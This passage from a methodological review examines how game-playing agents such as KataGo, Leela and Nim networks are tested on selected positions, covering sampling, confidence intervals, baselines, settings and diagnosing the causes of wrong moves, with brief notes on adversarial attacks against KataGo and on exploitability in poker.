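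For newer models, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) names OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at chess, citing its win in a 2025 exhibition tournament between language models. That result ranks the entrants but does not show how often o3 chose a good move, and it does not cover models released since. Hu and colleagues did check six models from late 2025 position by position, but they tested whether evaluations were consistent and did not grade moves.

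A test that grades language models' moves should count illegal moves separately from bad legal ones. Otherwise, a model that loses track of the pieces could get the same score as one that tracks them correctly but calculates badly, though the two would need different fixes.

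## What the cases share, and what an analysis of positions cannot show

The seven cases differ in where the positions came from, how the researchers knew the right answer, and how much search they allowed.

| Case | Source of positions | Reference answer | Search budget | Where the error lay | Did more search cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | All positions or a random sample, plus selected examples | Nim-sum | 50 to 100 simulations in games, 4.2 million in the examples | Prior, and probably value | In one example of three |
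| Connect Four, Chomp and tic-tac-toe | The agents' own games, random play, every tic-tac-toe position | Solver | 25 to 800 simulations | Value in rare positions, where researchers separated the two | It often hid value errors |
| Chess endgames | Every position in nine small endings where a mistake was possible | Tablebase | 0 to 1,600 simulations, more in selected positions | Prior at first, value in many of the errors left after search | Almost always |
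| Go endgames | 22 composed problems and positions derived from them | Exact solver | 0 to 102,400 visits, over 200,000 in two problems | Mostly value | Sometimes, but it also introduced errors |
| Composed chess and Hex positions | Puzzles and generated patterns | Known solutions and forced replies | 64 to 100 million simulations | Varied | In some, but not in Plaskett's puzzle |
| Positions with no known answer | Game records, generated boards, altered Go positions | Agreement between equivalent positions | 1 to 3,200 simulations for Leela | Final evaluation, cause mostly unknown | It made contradictions rarer |
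| Ladders and rings in Go | Games that reached the pattern | The course of the game and an expert's judgment | Up to 10 million visits in games, a billion in five positions | Mostly value | It reduced losses but failed in those five positions |

More search usually corrected an error if the network's values became accurate a few moves later. More search did not help when the network misjudged most of the positions beneath the right move, because the extra simulations returned more wrong values. A bad prior alone seldom caused a lasting error. The worst failures involved bad values, with or without a bad prior. This pattern rests on a few dozen positions that researchers studied closely, mostly because the program had failed there. It describes how failures persist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

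### How the positions were chosen

A position picked because the program fails on it proves that a failure exists. To estimate how often the program fails, an evaluator also has to count the positions where it succeeds.

If a program fails in a fraction f of positions, the chance of finding at least one failure among m independent tries is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

Lan and colleagues' attack with pointless stones ran KataGo's raw network about 128,000 times per game and succeeded in 92% of games. With m = 128,000, the formula gives 92% when f is about 1 in 50,000. The tries were not really independent, but the calculation shows how a very rare failure can occur in almost every game.

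Searching for failures also changes how often large and small disagreements appear. Fluri and colleagues evolved chess boards to make Leela's evaluations disagree after a rotation. Between 0.08% and 0.2% of these boards produced a gap above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random boards, but only about 9% produced a gap above 0.05, compared with 15% of random boards. Leela therefore looks less consistent on the evolved boards at the 0.75 threshold and more consistent at the 0.05 threshold.

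Three ways of choosing positions let an evaluator estimate a failure rate. *Exhaustive* testing covers every position in a defined class, as in the chess endgames. It has no sampling error but is practical only when the class is small and the reference answers are easy to obtain.

Random sampling gives every position in the class the same chance of selection. Zhou and Riis tested their value network on 10,000 random positions from the seven-heap Nim board. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain the network's poor result. The Connect Four and Chomp tests instead used positions reached by random moves, and random play reaches some positions far more often than others.

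*Stratified* sampling divides the positions into groups, draws a set number from each, and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. Suppose 95% of the positions in an endgame are common types, where a program errs 1% of the time, and 5% are rare types, where it errs 20% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. A random sample of 1,000 positions would contain only about 50 rare ones, and the standard error for that group would be 5.7 percentage points. Drawing 500 positions from each group reduces this to 1.8 points and leaves the overall estimate about as precise as before. Without the weights, the estimated overall error rate would be 10.5%.

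### What 56 positions can establish

Kong and colleagues' plain Connect Four agent matched the solver on 33 of 56 sampled positions, and the agent trained with solver labels matched it on 43. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the rate behind such a count:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of positions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 33 of 56, p is 0.589 and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. For 43 of 56, it runs from 0.64 to 0.86. The Chomp agent matched the solver on all 34 sampled positions, but its interval runs from 0.90 to 1, so it could still be making a mistake in one position out of ten.

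The two Connect Four intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether the agents differ. Kong and colleagues list the same random seeds for evaluating both agents, so both probably faced the same 56 positions. In that case the informative positions are those where exactly one agent was right. If the agents were equally good, each of these positions would be equally likely to favor either agent, like a coin toss. The totals of 33 and 43 are compatible with very different splits:

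| Positions only the plain agent got right | Positions only the agent with solver labels got right | Chance of so uneven a split between equally good agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 14 | 3% |
| 13 | 23 | 13% |

The top row would be strong evidence that the solver labels helped, and the bottom row would be weak evidence. Kong and colleagues do not publish the results position by position, so a reader cannot tell which row is closest to the actual results. Publishing them would have made the comparison more precise and required no extra tests.

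Counting repeated tests of the same position as independent can make a success rate look more certain than it is. Husna and Müller ran KataGo's strong network five times on each of 22 Go problems, with 100 visits, and it solved 16.2 on average, or 81 successes in 110 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 65% to 81% for the success rate. Using the 22 problems as the sample size widens the interval to about 53% to 87%.

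The wider interval is the right one for predicting how KataGo would do on other problems of the same kind. If KataGo always solved some problems and never solved the rest, the repeats would add nothing to that prediction. They do help measure how reliably KataGo solves these particular 22 problems.

Kong and colleagues' 60 games per agent were played by networks from three training runs, so they are better evidence about those three networks than about the training method. Another thousand games with the same networks would not show how much a network from a fourth run would differ.

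### Rare mistakes and common ones

A plain count of mistakes gives every position equal weight, while the number of games a mistake spoils depends on how often play reaches the position. Suppose that two agents take a test of 100 won positions:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the agent gives away the win | 10 | 2 |
| Share of games that reach each of these positions | 0.1% | 5% |
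| Games spoiled per 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Agent A makes five times as many mistakes on the test but would spoil a tenth as many games, assuming no game reaches more than one of these positions and the opponent punishes every mistake.

Haque and colleagues counted each legal chess endgame position once, so a position that no sensible game would produce counts as much as a textbook one. Anderson and colleagues took their positions from about 200 million online games and counted each as often as players reached it. The 320,000 most frequent positions supplied more than a quarter of their amateur decisions (6.6 million of 24.6 million). The chess endgame results are therefore better evidence of what Leela has learned, while weighting positions by how often they occur would better show how often its errors would spoil a game.

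The weights depend on the players as well as the game. Large rings are rare in KataGo's games against itself. If they appeared in one game in 10,000, KataGo would lose at most 0.01% of its games by misjudging them. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained created them on purpose and won most of its games. An evaluator who takes frequencies from ordinary games therefore assumes that no opponent will look for the weakness. For an agent used as an analysis tool, the weights should come from the positions that users submit.

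### What a random player would score

Anderson and colleagues use "blunder potential" to mean the share of legal moves in a position that are mistakes. A player who picks legal moves at random has an expected test score of one minus the average blunder potential of the test's positions.

Suppose an agent scores 90% on an easy set, where eight of every ten legal moves are correct, and 40% on a hard set, where one in ten is. Choosing moves at random would score 80% and 10% on average. One common correction divides the agent's improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). By this measure the agent does better on the easy set, scoring 0.50 there and 0.33 on the hard set.

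Anderson and colleagues' formula leads to the opposite conclusion. Its parameter c, which measures a player's preference for sound moves over blunders, equals the player's odds of a correct move divided by a random player's odds. For the easy set it is 9 / 4, or 2.25. For the hard set it is 0.667 / 0.111, or 6. Reasonable corrections can disagree, so the baseline should appear next to the score so that readers can apply the one that suits their question.

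The accuracy of an agent's judgments about who is winning should often be compared with that of the best constant answer. In Zhou and Riis's experiment with lookup tables on the five-heap Nim board, the value table reached 80% accuracy, but it would have scored 90% by marking every position as won. Part of the shortfall may come from positions that training never reached, because their values stay at the initial 0 and so count as neither won nor lost.

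### The settings are part of the agent

The same network and search can play differently under different settings, so a test result describes only the combination tested. For example, Zhou and Riis switched off the training noise, which makes up a quarter of each prior, for evaluation. The five-heap position where the search almost never tried the winning move has 23 legal moves. If that move had a prior of 0.07%, the noise would have raised it on average to 0.75 × 0.07% + 25% / 23, or about 1.1%. The search would then have returned to the move far sooner, and an evaluator who left the noise on might never have found the blind spot.

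Haque and colleagues changed two of Leela's normal settings. They used a single thread, because results vary between runs when several threads work at once. They also turned off *smart pruning*, which drops less promising moves early, so the search explored more widely than it does in the version most people use.

Thread counts also complicate comparisons between search budgets. In Wang and colleagues' longest matches, KataGo ran 10 threads for a million visits per move and 1,024 threads for ten million. Parallel threads select positions to evaluate before one another's results are available, so each visit in the longer search may have improved play less. KataGo lost somewhat less often with ten million visits, but with only 50 games at each budget, chance could explain the difference. The extra threads could also have hidden a larger benefit from search.

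The move history can affect an agent's output even when, under the rules, it doesn't affect which move is right. Maharaj and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's input in chess includes the positions after the last eight half-moves. A composed position has no move history, so the evaluator has to invent one or leave that part of the input blank. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to the test with pointless stones in Go. They object that the altered history implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, which would rarely happen in its own games.

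A weakness may be specific to some versions of a network. The ring attacker trained against KataGo's latest network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different versions have their own weaknesses. A result reported for "KataGo" without naming the network file is therefore hard to repeat or compare with a later test.

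### Finding the cause of a wrong move

Several different faults can produce the same wrong move, so an evaluator cannot identify the fault from the move alone. The evaluator has to change one part of the program and keep the rest the same.

| Suspected cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Prior | Search again with a higher prior for the right move, keeping the values and budget |
| Value | Replace the network's values with correct ones from a solver, keeping the prior and budget |
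| Search | Keep the network and raise the budget, start the search after the right move, or use another search method |
| Training positions | Train the same network again, starting some games from positions of this type |
| Network or input | Train the same network on correct answers for the same positions |

Boige and colleagues isolated the effect of the values this way in Connect Four. Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela the first move of Plaskett's puzzle and showed that the difficulty was in choosing that move. However, the prior, the values and the search budget all influence that choice, so the experiment does not show which of them was responsible.

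Blame cannot always be divided between the parts. Take a good move that the search has visited once, and whose Q value is lower than the favorite's by G. If the selection formula's constant is 1 and the favorite's own exploration bonus is negligible, the search returns to the good move when its bonus, P × √N / 2, exceeds G. This happens after about

N = (2G / P)²

simulations. With a prior P of 0.001 and a gap G of 0.8, N is 2,560,000. Raising the prior tenfold reduces N to 25,600, and so does shrinking the gap tenfold. An evaluator who tried only a better prior would blame the prior, and one who tried only better values would blame the values. Trying each change alone and then both together shows how they interact.

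A comparison may also change more than its designers intended. In the five-heap Nim experiment, the policy learned with lookup tables was about twice as accurate as the network's under the same search and training settings. This is good evidence that the policy network limited the program's play on that board, but the experiment did not test the larger boards where the network did worst.

Zhou and Riis's other control was the partisan version of Nim, in which one player may take counters only from heaps a, c and e and the other only from b and d. Within ten rounds of training, the network learned to take one counter at a time, which is a best move in every position because it leaves the player as many later turns as possible. Zhou and Riis meant to remove parity from the game, but they also removed nearly all of the decision, because the network never had to learn which heap to reduce or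 by how much.

In the example position, the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2 counters, so each player has eight. Whoever moves first runs out first and loses against correct play. No move there could be a mistake by the standard used for chess endgames, so the network's preference for taking one counter is weak evidence of skill.

Improvement after training on new positions can mislead in a similar way. Training KataGo on ring positions helped it against the original attacker, which suggests that the lack of such positions in its earlier training had contributed to the weakness. But the network could have learned to recognize only that attacker's rings. Testing it on ring positions that differ from the training examples would help distinguish a general improvement from a narrow one.

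### Games with hidden information

In all of the games above, both players see the whole position, so its correct result does not depend on how they reached it, except under rules such as those on repetition. In poker, the best decision depends on how the opponent would have played hands they may not hold.

Suppose Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Anna draws a card that Ben cannot see, which is equally likely to be a winning or a losing card. She may then bet one more chip. If she does, Ben either folds, which gives Anna the pot, or calls by adding a chip. If Ben calls, or if Anna does not bet, she takes the pot if she has a winning card, and Ben takes it otherwise.

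Anna always bets with a winning card and bluffs with a fraction b of her losing cards. Compared with folding, a call gains Ben three chips if Anna is bluffing and costs him one if she is not. His average gain from calling is

(3b − 1) / (1 + b).

Calling gains Ben a third of a chip on average if Anna bluffs with half of her losing cards, but loses him a third of a chip if she bluffs with a fifth of them. He sees the same bet in both cases, so an answer key that listed only the visible position could not show whether he should call.

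The problem remains even if Ben knows how often Anna bluffs. When b is one third, calling and folding are equally good, so a test of single decisions would accept either every time. But if Ben always folds, Anna can bet on every hand and collect the two chips in the pot each time. If he calls two thirds of her bets, she can average no more than 1.33 chips a hand. The mistake of always folding therefore shows up only in the pattern of his decisions.

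Researchers can measure this kind of weakness by evaluating the whole strategy. Wang and colleagues describe *exploitability*, the amount the best possible opponent would gain beyond the game's value under perfect play. In this example, the exploitability of always folding is 2 − 1.33, or 0.67 chips per hand. Wang and colleagues write that exploitability can be calculated exactly in some small games but not in one as large as Go. Researchers have used search to find a lower bound on it in some poker variants, and training an attacker, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, also gives a lower bound.

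### What to report

A published test of a program on selected positions should state:

- **Selection.** How the researchers found the positions, how many they examined, and whether they kept any because the program had failed.
- **Independence.** How many distinct positions remain after removing rotations, reflections and color swaps, and how many games or problems they come from.
- **Answers.** The source of the reference answers, what counts as a mistake, and the numbers of legal and correct moves in each position.
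- **Agent.** The program version, network file, search budget, number of threads, noise, pruning and move history, with the rule for choosing the final move.
- **Outputs.** For each position, the prior and value for both the right move and the move played, recorded before search, and the visits and Q values at several search budgets.
- **Uncertainty.** An interval based on the number of independent positions, with repeated searches and separate training runs counted apart, and results for each position so that others can compare agents directly.
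- **Baseline and weights.** The score of a random player or the best constant answer, and, for any claim about results in games, how often each position arises and against which opponents.
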